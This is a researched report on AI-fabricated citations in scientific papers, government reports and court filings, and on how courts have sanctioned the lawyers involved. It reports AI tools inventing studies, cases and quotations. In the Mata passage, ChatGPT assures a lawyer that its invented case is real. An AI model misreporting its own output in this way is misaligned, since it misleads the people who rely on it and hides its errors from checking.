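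Vincent AI and o1-preview both improved the quality of the work on four of the six assignments, according to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that work done with Vincent AI contained hallucinations about as often as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones. This is encouraging for tools that retrieve sources, but the participants were students with no client or judge to answer to. There were 127 in the draft study and 137 in the published one, according to *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* from Clio, which now sells Vincent.

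No test has measured how often such errors survive a working lawyer's ordinary checking. Suppose 17% of a tool's answers contain a hallucination. If lawyers catch nine in ten of these, 1.7% of all answers still mislead them; if they catch half, 8.5% do. Nobody knows what share lawyers actually catch, or how often the tools fail on everyday questions.

Court records reveal errors that somebody noticed, including some in cases involving commercial tools, such as *United States v. Farris*. They don't show how many lawyers used the same tools and filed accurate documents, or how many false holdings went unnoticed.

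## Invented sources in published research and government reports

References in scientific papers are easier to check at scale than those in court filings, because large public indexes list most of the cited articles. But authors rarely record whether a language model supplied a reference, so researchers have to infer this from the published text. One group measured how much the share of untraceable references has risen since chatbots arrived, and another searched biomedical papers for individual fakes.

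### Measuring the rise in untraceable references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, most of them dated between January 2020 and August 2025. The papers come from four collections. Three hold preprints, which authors post before peer review: arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The fourth is a 10% random sample of recent papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles.

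The researchers looked up each reference's title in two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1%. Many of the unmatched references were websites and other non-academic sources, or had titles the software had misread. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, identified the non-academic sources for removal, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Cleaning up the remaining titles and searching again cut it to 1.54%. Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar for the rest. They accepted a reference if Google Scholar had a clear record of the work, or if several papers cited a work with that title.

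A reference that fails all these steps may still be real. Authors misspelled titles and cited obscure books long before ChatGPT. In all four collections, the unmatched share was fairly steady until late 2022 and then climbed. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier level as the ordinary error rate and count only the rise above it:

excess = unmatched share now − unmatched share expected from the years before language models

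Suppose that 1.00% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.39% have none now. If language models caused the whole increase of 0.39 percentage points, they invented 0.39/1.39, or 28%, of the unmatched references, and the other 72% are ordinary errors. The method can therefore estimate how many references were invented, but it can't identify them.

| Collection | References checked | Excess in August 2025 | Roughly one reference in | Estimated inventions that month |
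|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 256 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 476 | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 52 | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 370 | 8,140 |

SSRN's high rate has the weakest support because it is based on only about 40,000 references that month, if 767 is 1.91% of the total, compared with about 860,000 for arXiv. The PubMed Central count of 8,140 seems to be scaled up from the sample to the whole archive. It is 0.27% of about 3 million references, but the sample averages fewer than 300,000 a month.

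Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references across the four collections in 2025. This assumes that the trend to August continued to the end of the year. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central. "About 150,000" would better reflect the method's precision.

Most of the increase came from papers with a few untraceable references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by 0.1 points. A handful of authors submitting wholly fabricated papers would have produced the opposite pattern.

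Screening stops some of these references. The rate of invented references was 2.2% among manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected, far higher than among those they accepted, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references still got through. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. That figure doesn't count any fakes that journals kept out by rejecting the paper, but it shows that editors, reviewers and authors seldom removed a fake reference from a paper that was published.

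### Whether language models caused the rise

The timing is consistent with chatbots being a cause, since the steepest rise in untraceable references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, when chatbots were starting to search for sources as well as polish prose. Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much AI-style wording each arXiv abstract contained. Subfields with more of it had more untraceable references (a correlation of 0.44), as did individual papers with more of it. Senior authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62% fewer earlier papers than those on comparable papers. Less experienced researchers are probably keener to use chatbots and slower to spot a fake title.

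None of this is direct evidence, and other causes could have contributed. Indexes take time to add new work, so recent papers may cite articles that aren't listed yet. Fast-moving fields cite a lot of new work and also use AI heavily, so this delay could explain some of the correlation between AI use and unmatched references. The Google Scholar search should reduce this problem because it usually picks up new papers quickly. Growth in paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts, could also increase the number of fake references, though the mills may themselves use chatbots. And if a model rewords a real paper's title, the reference could go unmatched even though the paper exists.

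Other features of the method also push the estimate down. It misses fake references that authors notice and delete. More seriously, the researchers accepted a title if several papers cited it, so an invented article passes once enough authors have copied the reference. This test will miss more fakes as they spread, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that appear in other papers' reference lists but lead to no real publication.

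Language models are still the best explanation for most of the excess, because no other proposed cause accounts so well for the timing of the rise, its link to AI-style writing and its spread across thousands of otherwise ordinary papers. This conclusion applies to the literature as a whole, but an untraceable reference in one paper is weak evidence that its author used a chatbot.

### The Lancet audit

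In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) looked for individual fakes instead. (The letter is separate from the test of 26 models that Topaz also led.) They examined 2.5 million papers added to PubMed Central's open-access collection between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. The papers contained 125.6 million references, but they checked only the 97.1 million that carried a PMID (PubMed's article number).

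For each reference, the software compared the title in the citing paper with the title of the article that the PMID belonged to. Where the titles differed, it filtered out formatting problems, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then removed references that looked like loose versions of real titles. The software searched for the rest in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and classed a reference as fabricated if none of the four had it. Three reviewers checked 500 entries without seeing the software's verdicts. By their judgment, 91% of the references it classed as fabricated really were.

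The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one. The proportion rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the part of 2026 that the audit covered, roughly a tenfold increase since 2023. The twelvefold rise that news reports often describe is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from about 4 to 51.3 by the end of 2025.

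CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that 2,564 of the affected papers had one or two fabricated references and 246 had three or more. In a 2025 paper on a technique in urological surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. The fabricated references all matched the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists.

The audit could not determine why any reference was false, as Practical Neurology notes. Topaz and colleagues list paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes. They found signs of paper mills in one surgical journal, where two authors shared 11 papers with 15 fabricated references on subjects as far from surgery as gene-editing diagnostics. AI is known to have caused at least one fake citation, in a paper of Topaz's own. According to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations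 in biomedical studies, researchers find*, an AI app inserted it while he was using the app to polish the paper, and it got past several rounds of review before an editor caught it.

### Why the two counts differ

The two studies disagree widely about the same archive. The Lancet audit checked about 39 references per paper, so its rate for the end of 2025 works out as:

51.3 ÷ (10,000 × 39) = 0.013%, or about one reference in 7,600

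Zhao and colleagues' figure for PubMed Central in August 2025 is 0.27%, about 20 times as high.

Much of the gap probably comes from the PMIDs. An invented article has no PMID of its own, so it could enter the Lancet audit only if an author, a chatbot or a publisher's software had attached a real article's number to it. Topaz and colleagues left out the 23% of references without a PMID. They describe these as mostly websites, books and reports, but invented articles would be among them too. They also measured how often the software was right when it flagged a reference as fake, but not how many fakes it missed. Their count of 4,046 is best read as a minimum (perhaps 3,700 after allowing for false alarms). Zhao and colleagues' excess may include some real papers with garbled titles, so the true rate could lie between the two figures. I expect it is nearer the higher one, because the PMID rule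 must exclude many fakes.

Neither study provides much evidence about institutional references. Zhao and colleagues removed non-academic sources, and the PMID rule excludes most guidelines, regulators' notices and government reports. A researcher could fill this gap by applying the excess method to a single issuer, such as NICE. They would check every reference to NICE guidance in papers from 2020 to 2022 and from 2025 against NICE's own list, then compare the share with no match in each period.

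### How an invented study could reach a clinical guideline

Publishers have corrected very few of the affected papers. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, publishers had not responded to 98.4% of them by the time of the audit, which leaves about 45 that received a response.

Invented references were 57% more common in review articles than in other papers (16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000), which matters for institutions because their guideline panels often rely on reviews. Suppose a review states that a drug halves the risk of a complication and cites an invented trial. A medical college's guideline panel that trusts the review could turn the claim into a recommendation and cite only the review. A chatbot could then quote the real guideline accurately, and every check of that reference would pass, even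 though the evidence behind the recommendation does not exist.

Topaz told CBS News that fake references "will end up in those guidelines", but as far as is known, no guideline recommendation has yet been publicly traced to an invented study. Panels that do their own systematic reviews have some protection, because they need the full text of each trial to extract its results, and an invented trial has no full text. The risk is greater for background statements and expert-opinion recommendations, where a panel may rely on a review's summary without checking it.

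### Government documents

Zhao and colleagues expect invented sources to be more common in government reports than in science, because governments have no comparable indexes or peer review. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The evidence so far consists of individual cases, such as the five in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026), an article on AI hallucinations that embarrassed governments. These cases came to light because somebody checked the sources, so they can't show how often sources are invented. The evidence that AI was responsible is also much stronger in some cases than in others.

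#### The US teen pregnancy notices

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services published two notices inviting applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. The notices required every programme to teach "body literacy", which the department described as an understanding of how the body works when healthy. Two counties and two non-profits sued in *Hennepin County v. HHS*. One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked up the seven articles the notices cited and stated in a sworn declaration that five could not be found as cited.

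Two of the five appeared not to exist. The other three named real authors but the wrong journals, and their titles resembled those of articles these authors had published elsewhere. The plaintiffs' brief, published by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), argues that even the real articles would not have helped the department. The notices cited one for a claim about "adolescent sexual decision-making", but the closest real article concerns sexually transmitted infections in adults with several partners. They cited another for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent, but the real article reviews fertility-tracking methods of family planning.

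Judge Christopher Cooper of the US District Court for the District of Columbia accepted the point in his *Memorandum Opinion* of 19 August 2026. He wrote that the notices cited studies that "appear either not to exist or not to support" the claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

Both statements are weaker than they may sound. Cooper was deciding whether to block the policy temporarily, on evidence that the government had not contested. The government did not mention the citations in the part of its *Defendants' Response to Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that defends the notices as reasonable, and wrote that a full discussion of the merits was not possible in an emergency. The plaintiffs had called AI use a reasonable inference. Nobody produced drafts, software records or testimony from whoever wrote the notices, and Cooper did not find that the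 department had used AI. The inference is unproven but good, since Niimi got the same kind of errors from GPT-4.1, with real authors credited with slightly wrong titles in the wrong journals.

The citations were also a small part of the case. Cooper held that the policy was probably unlawful for several other reasons, including vague terms, poor evidence for teaching only abstinence, and the department's failure to explain its change of course. In *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Cooper (2026) granted only part of the plaintiffs' request, blocking the new policy but declining to restore the grants that the department had already ended. The parties were still filing papers in mid-September, according to Georgetown Law's case docket (2026).

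Some coverage made the ruling sound stronger than it was. The headline of HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026) is hard to reconcile with Cooper's refusal to restore the existing grants. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) states that a judge "found" the policy rested on citations that do not exist. It also misattributes a genuine quotation about how the grants work to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Cooper's opinion attributes the quotation to the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. People made mistakes like this long before chatbots, so an error alone can't prove that anyone used AI.

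#### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In 2025 the Australian arm of the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited nonexistent works and attributed them to real scholars. Deloitte disclosed that it had used AI.

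The report also attributed an invented quotation to the judge in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a 2019 Federal Court case about "robodebt", an automated scheme that unlawfully demanded money from people on welfare. In the terms used here, this is invented content in a real document. It was arguably worse than the nonexistent academic works, because a government department was relying on the report to explain its legal position.

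In October 2025, Deloitte issued a corrected version that removed the quotation and the nonexistent works, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. In the new version, the firm disclosed that it had used a version of GPT-4o in preparing the report. Deloitte did not say that the model had produced the errors, though this is a strong inference. The firm and the department both maintained that the findings and recommendations still stood. Rudge was less sure, pointing out that Deloitte had replaced some single fake references with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not come from any particular source.

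#### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025 a US government commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health that cited more than 500 studies and other sources. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the sources did not appear to exist, in a story that also ran in Undark as *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025). One was a study of adolescent anxiety attributed to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author. Keyes does study mental health, but she was surprised to hear of the citation.

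Seven fabricated sources out of 522 footnotes (HealthDay's figure) is a rate of about 1.3%. This is a minimum because the reporters may have missed some. At least 21 links also led to dead pages, which should be counted separately. NOTUS also found real studies whose conclusions were misstated, which a count of missing documents would not include.

The evidence of AI use is more direct here than in the *Hennepin* case. *The Washington Post* found that some web addresses in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds to citations. A person typing a reference would have no reason to add it, so somebody almost certainly used an OpenAI product to find or format at least some of the sources. The marker doesn't show that the same product invented the seven missing sources. The White House attributed the problems to formatting and issued a corrected version.

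#### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's government withdrew a draft national policy on artificial intelligence in 2026 after it emerged that some of the academic sources in its reference list were fictitious. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper checks. His account carries some weight because his own department was responsible for the draft and he had little reason to volunteer an embarrassing explanation. But his wording suggests that he was inferring the cause, which makes his account weaker evidence than Deloitte's disclosure, which named the model the firm had used.

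## Fabricated rulings in court and the penalties for them

By October 2026, courts and tribunals had discussed AI-invented legal material in more than 2,000 decisions. Unlike tests of models, these decisions often record what a lawyer filed, who noticed the problem and how the lawyer explained it. They also show how courts punish such errors and why some lawyers have paid far more than others.

### How many cases courts have recorded

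The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin maintains the best-known list of these cases, a public database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It held 116 decisions in May 2025, when a blog post of the same name (Willison, 2025) drew attention to it, and 719 in January 2026, when Social Science Space published *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026). The total was 1,455 on 17 May 2026. On 10 October it was 2,184, including 1,492 decisions from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data and analysed the list on 12 October.

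To qualify for Charlotin's list, a decision must discuss AI use more than in passing, and the court must find or imply that a party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin makes some exceptions for decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He leaves out mere accusations. Like other court records, the list omits undetected errors and accurate filings, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

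Some entries record only a warning or an order to explain, not a sanction. Of the 587 US entries that involve a lawyer, Vaquill found 116 with a professional sanction and 158 with a sum of money above $1. These sums, which include awards of the other side's legal fees, had a median of $3,000.

Self-represented litigants are the largest US group, with 885 entries, or 59%. They usually have no subscription to a legal database and no training in how to check a case. Most entries for lawyers (466 of 587) don't identify the tool, listing it as "Implied" or "Unidentified". About 57 mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. These counts don't show which tools are more reliable, because nobody knows how many lawyers use each one.

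Sometimes it is unclear whether a lawyer used AI at all. In *State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026, a lawyer admitted that two cases in her brief did not exist but denied using generative AI to write that part. The court did not determine where the cases came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a different tracker, from the company Axis Intelligence, still listed generative AI as the system involved.

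The barrister Matthew Lee knew of only two or three British cases of fabricated citations in February 2025. His tracker reached 76 in early September 2026 (Lee, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 eight weeks later (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) found 111 Canadian decisions that mentioned at least 211 nonexistent cases. The exact number is unknown because 54 of the decisions did not identify the citations. Macintosh Zheng is building a citation-checking tool, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

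| Collection | Entries | From self-represented litigants | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin, US entries to 10 October 2026 | 1,492 | 59% | Decisions that find or imply reliance on hallucinated material, with some exceptions |
| Lee, UK entries to 28 October 2026 | 100 | 64% | Confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors, and related false citations |
| Macintosh Zheng, Canada, January 2024 to 10 March 2026 | 111 | 78% | Published decisions that flag nonexistent cases, whatever the cause |

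The rules for inclusion differ too much for the table to show which country has the worst problem. Lee's figure for self-represented litigants also covers lawyers who represent themselves and companies without a lawyer. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that a separate search by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. Some of those cases involved no false citation, including one in which a police officer had used Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement.

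### The duty to read what a brief cites

A lawyer who signs a court document vouches for its contents. In US federal trial courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure imposes this duty and requires legal arguments to rest on existing law or on a good-faith case for changing it. Appeals courts have similar rules, and professional codes add duties of competence, diligence and honesty toward the court. Sharp (2025) explains in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* that lawyers in England owe comparable duties, which the High Court can enforce under its inherent powers.

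The fullest recent account is the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an order that disciplined two lawyers. The judges wrote that a lawyer breaks the rules "at the point of signing and filing", not during research or drafting. The duty is therefore the same whether an invented case came from a chatbot, an assistant or the lawyer's imagination. The person who signs must read every cited authority and confirm that it is real and supports the argument. A lawyer who cites a fake case is not excused by later pointing out that a real case would have supported the same argument. The judges also warned that misstatements of real cases may be more dangerous in the long run than invented cases.

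Courts disagree about whether they need a separate rule for AI. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered making everyone who files a document certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Many of the 13 public comments called this unnecessary because existing rules already required accuracy, and the court dropped the idea. Ontario, by contrast, makes parties certify that the authorities in their written arguments are authentic, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new American court rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist "and are accurately cited".

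Macintosh Zheng points out that a self-represented litigant who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases will sign a certificate in good faith even when those cases are fake. The certificate may still help if it prompts the person to look the cases up and they know how to do so.

### Invented cases in New York and London

*Mata v. Avianca* made the problem famous in 2023. Lawyers for a man with an injury claim against an airline used ChatGPT to research a brief, which cited at least six rulings that did not exist. One, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, listed a real judge on its panel, and its citation led to a different case. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the rulings, the man's lawyers stood by them and filed what they presented as copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

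Judge P. Kevin Castel found that two of the lawyers had acted in bad faith. He ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Charlotin notes that Castel imposed the penalty partly because the lawyers had defended the fake opinions instead of promptly correcting the record.

The leading English case began as a claim against a London council. The claimant's legal argument cited five invented cases, and when the other side challenged them, the claimant's lawyers apologised but declined to explain. According to *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI*, they also hoped the council was not raising the errors "as technicalities". In the first ruling, *R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey* (Ritchie, 2025), the judge was scathing about the solicitors for describing the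 fake cases as "minor citation errors". New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that he could not make a finding that AI was to blame. He nevertheless referred the legal team to their regulators and ordered them to pay wasted costs, which compensate the other side for expenses caused by a lawyer's misconduct.

Two senior judges then considered the case alongside *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* in June 2025. The barrister in *Ayinde* denied that AI had produced the cases. The judges decided that her conduct was serious enough for contempt of court, an offence that can lead to prison, but did not start proceedings. They took into account that she was junior, that there were questions about her supervision and that her regulator already had the case. They also put responsibility on her seniors. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025)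 reports that heads of barristers' chambers and partners in law firms must take "practical and effective measures" to make sure everyone understands their duties.

### The winery case

*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, led to the largest monetary penalty among the US entries in Charlotin's database. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* reconstructs what happened from the court's orders. In January 2025 the plaintiffs filed a motion that cited two nonexistent cases. Their next brief, on 4 April, cited seven more. That same day, the defendants' lawyers pointed out the first two and suggested that AI had made them up. The plaintiffs filed a notice of corrections that did not deal with the fake cases, and then a third brief that cited another six.

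In May the lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, filed new versions of the briefs that left out the fake citations but kept the statements of law they had supported, now with no source. Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted "coverup". Unrebutted evidence suggested that one of the plaintiffs, Joanne Couvrette, had used AI to draft the briefs. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* quotes Clarke as writing that her and Brigandi's silence "speaks volumes". In July 2026 Brigandi told the court that he had never used AI.

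Clarke calculated the fine with prices that an Oregon appeals court had set nine days earlier, $500 for a false citation and $1,000 for a false quotation:

15 × $500 + 8 × $1,000 = $15,500

Judge Clarke struck the briefs and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. He also ordered the two lawyers to pay $94,704 of the defendants' legal fees, which brought the total, including the fine, to $110,204. Brigandi owes the whole fine and 85% of the fees. Tim Murphy, the Oregon lawyer whose participation allowed Brigandi, a Californian, to appear there, owes the other 15%. Murphy had not written or signed the briefs, but Clarke held that he had wrongly chosen not to oversee the work. In July 2026, the plaintiffs appealed later rulings in the case.

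### False quotations from real cases

In *Mata*, anyone who looked up the cases would have discovered that they were fabricated. Two appeals court decisions from 2026 concern briefs that cited real authorities but attributed invented content to them.

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), the Fifth Circuit's chief judge lists 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in one reply brief. For example, the brief claimed that an earlier decision had reversed a sanctions award when it had upheld one. The judges found the errors themselves and ordered the lawyer, Heather Hersh, to explain how she had checked her work.

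Hersh replied that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". When the judges asked which ones, she named several legal databases. The judges checked the summaries on CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw and found none of the false quotations. Two others she named, Casetext and vLex, are generative AI products. Hersh admitted using AI only when the judges asked directly, and even then said she had used it just to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs. The judges did not believe her and fined her $2,500. A lower court had already sanctioned her in another case, without a fine, and told her to be more diligent and candid.

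In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit had appointed a lawyer to represent a man appealing his sentence. The first sign of AI use was the brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", because CoCounsel is an AI product from Westlaw's owner. The judges then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited. The brief also cited an earlier case as reversing a longer sentence for a defendant's leadership role, but the court in that case had upheld it.

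The lawyer, Steven Howe, admitted everything. A member of his staff had uploaded documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, and he then worked on it for six hours without properly checking the authorities it cited. He had no disciplinary record in 40 years. The judges thanked him for his candour but removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. They also ordered new briefs from another lawyer, which delayed his client's appeal.

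### Passing off an invention as a typing error

In *LNU v. Blanche*, an asylum case, one of the lawyers, William Rounds, discovered while preparing for a hearing that two cited cases did not exist. No judge or opponent had raised the problem yet. Rounds told Mike Sethi, who had signed the brief, and Sethi asked the court to replace the fake cases with real ones, calling the originals "typographical errors".

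| Nonexistent case in the brief | Real case offered as the correction |
|---|---|
| FALSE: *Eduardo v. Garland*, 28 F.4th 742 (2022) | *Udo v. Garland*, 32 F.4th 1198 (2022) |
| FALSE: *Lay v. Holder*, 729 F.3d 962 (2013) | *Lai v. Holder*, 764 F.3d 1098 (2014) |

A typing error doesn't normally change a name, a volume and a page together. The replacements didn't support the brief's arguments either, and the fake *Eduardo* case turned up in another of Sethi's briefs. The order itself contains what a real slip looks like. One reference to a California case, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, gives the volume as 336 instead of 114, but the name and page are right, so a reader can still find it. (The order also swaps the error rates of the Lexis and Westlaw research tools.)

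At the hearing, Rounds repeatedly denied that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. Law graduates without a licence had written the arguments, and neither lawyer normally checked their citations. Both lawyers eventually accepted that AI had probably produced the errors. Even after the court ordered them to explain themselves, Sethi corrected a brief in another case by calling two invented citations "incorrect" without disclosing that the cases did not exist.

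The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months, according to ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*. Their clients had already won the appeal, so the penalty didn't depend on whether the false citations changed the result.

The Ohio Supreme Court imposed the harshest of these penalties on 24 November 2026, when it indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four invented cases in a lawsuit against the city. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes how the city's lawyers reported the fakes and a federal court told Wilson to produce the cases or explain why she couldn't. She filed 1,395 pages of case law that didn't include them. At a hearing she offered three other cases, and admitted using AI only when the judge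 asked. The federal court fined her $7,500, and she had paid none of it by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

The suspension was for more than the AI errors. The disciplinary complaint covered five client matters, and she owed more than $647,000 in court judgments, most of it to former clients who had won a malpractice case against her. The case therefore doesn't show how the court would treat a lawyer whose only misconduct was citing four fake cases and evading questions about them.

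### What moved the penalty

The courts put most weight on what lawyers did after someone found the error. Elrod wrote that if Hersh had been more forthcoming, the court would probably have imposed "lesser sanctions". The Ninth Circuit wrote that an honest correction and an apology might also have reduced the sanctions on Sethi and Rounds. Judges have reason to insist on candor, because a lawyer who conceals the source of an error makes the court and the other side spend time looking for it.

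Other cases broadly fit this pattern, but they also show that candour doesn't guarantee a light penalty. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes the first case, and Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) describes *Amarsingh*. Vaquill summarises the other three.

| Case | What was false | Response | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock* (2025) | Two citations | Prompt admission and voluntary remedies | The remedies satisfied the court |
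| *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines* (2026) | Several nonexistent cases | Admitted using AI | $1,000 and a referral to disciplinary authorities |
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025) | Eight of nine cases cited | Candour, withdrawal of the motions and payment of the other side's fees | $3,000 for the drafter, who also lost permission to appear in the case |
| *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission* (2026) | At least 15 citations and nine quotations | Detailed explanation and new office procedures | $10,000, reduced from at least $16,500 |
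| *People v. Crabill* (2023) | Fictitious cases | Falsely blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve |

The drafter in *Wadsworth* paid more than Hersh, even though the drafter was candid and Hersh was evasive. The number of false authorities probably explains part of the difference, and courts also consider a lawyer's past conduct, seniority and role in the case. ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases* reports that the judge in *Doiban* also noted the lawyer's serious health problems.

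The penalty depends partly on the court. The law firm Kegler Brown compared *Farris* with a decision from another appeals court four days earlier and concluded that judges agree on the duty to verify but not on how harshly to punish a breach. In Mississippi, a judge removed all four lawyers from one case after both sides filed invented citations. She also barred two of them from the district's federal courts for two years, according to the law firm Steptoe.

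Fines are also a poor measure of how severe a penalty is. Howe paid no fine, but he lost his fee for two briefs and his place in the case, which may well have cost him more than $2,500. The heaviest consequence in *Couvrette* fell partly on the clients, who permanently lost their claims.

### What to do after finding a false citation

A lawyer who discovers an invented or badly misstated authority in a filed document should tell the court and the other side immediately. The Ninth Circuit requires the notice to describe the error, such as a nonexistent case or a false quotation, and to disclose how it happened. A notice that says only "The brief contains errors in two citations" is not enough if the cases never existed.

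The lawyer also has to fix the argument. Brigandi's amended briefs failed because they kept statements of law that had lost their only support. A real case can replace a fabricated one only if it supports the point, and the court may still refuse the replacement. If nothing supports the point, the lawyer should withdraw it.

Lawyers should find out where the error came from before explaining it. Rounds told the judges that it looked like a copy-and-paste error without knowing whether the person who drafted the brief had used AI. Rounds could truthfully have said, "I don't know yet, and I am finding out." Lawyers should also check their other open cases, since the same drafter or tool may have supplied those citations too. They shouldn't ask the chatbot to verify its own work, because when one of the lawyers in *Mata* did so, ChatGPT replied that the fabricated case *Varghese* was real.

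### Prosecutors and decision-makers

A fabricated ruling can have more serious consequences when an official relies on it. In *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales, had charged a boy over something he allegedly did at age 11. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor reviewed the decision and chose to continue the prosecution. Her written reasons cited *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, supposedly a Court of Appeal ruling, three times. Six days later, the area's chief prosecutor confirmed her decision.

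The boy's lawyers did not receive the written reasons until 7 October, 13 days before the High Court heard his challenge to the decision. They looked for *R v J* and found it didn't exist. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that the prosecutor then said she had meant a real 2009 decision, *R v JTB*. The boy's lawyers argued that *R v JTB* didn't contain the legal propositions she had attributed to it. If they were right, it had the same problem as the replacement cases in *LNU*.

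On 29 October the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error didn't affect the outcome, and dismissed the boy's challenge. According to Bot Mutiny, the judgment doesn't mention AI. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI summary in an internet search, while the CPS said only that the error arose from online legal research. AI is therefore a likely source, but, as in *Hennepin County v. HHS*, no court has found that anyone used it.

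The CPS responded with an internal review, a much milder consequence than most of the lawyers above faced, even though the false ruling had contributed to a decision to keep prosecuting a child. This was the second known case involving the CPS, which admitted in February 2026 that one of its lawyers had cited nonexistent authorities in an extradition case. AI was probably the cause there too.

American government lawyers have filed false authorities too. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court found that a government lawyer had used AI to draft a brief with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings, and had not been candid about it. The judge wrote that the lawyer's position of trust would ordinarily justify serious sanctions, but issued only a public reprimand because the lawyer had already suffered professional consequences and left the job.

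Similar concerns have arisen over *Payne v. State* in Georgia, an arbitration award in Quebec that a court annulled, and an order from an Indian tribunal, though the use of AI in the Indian case is only alleged. Decisions like these need particular care. An opponent or judge can catch a false authority in a party's brief, but once it is in a decision, the losing party may have to appeal or bring another legal challenge to remove it.

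### Whether sanctions deter

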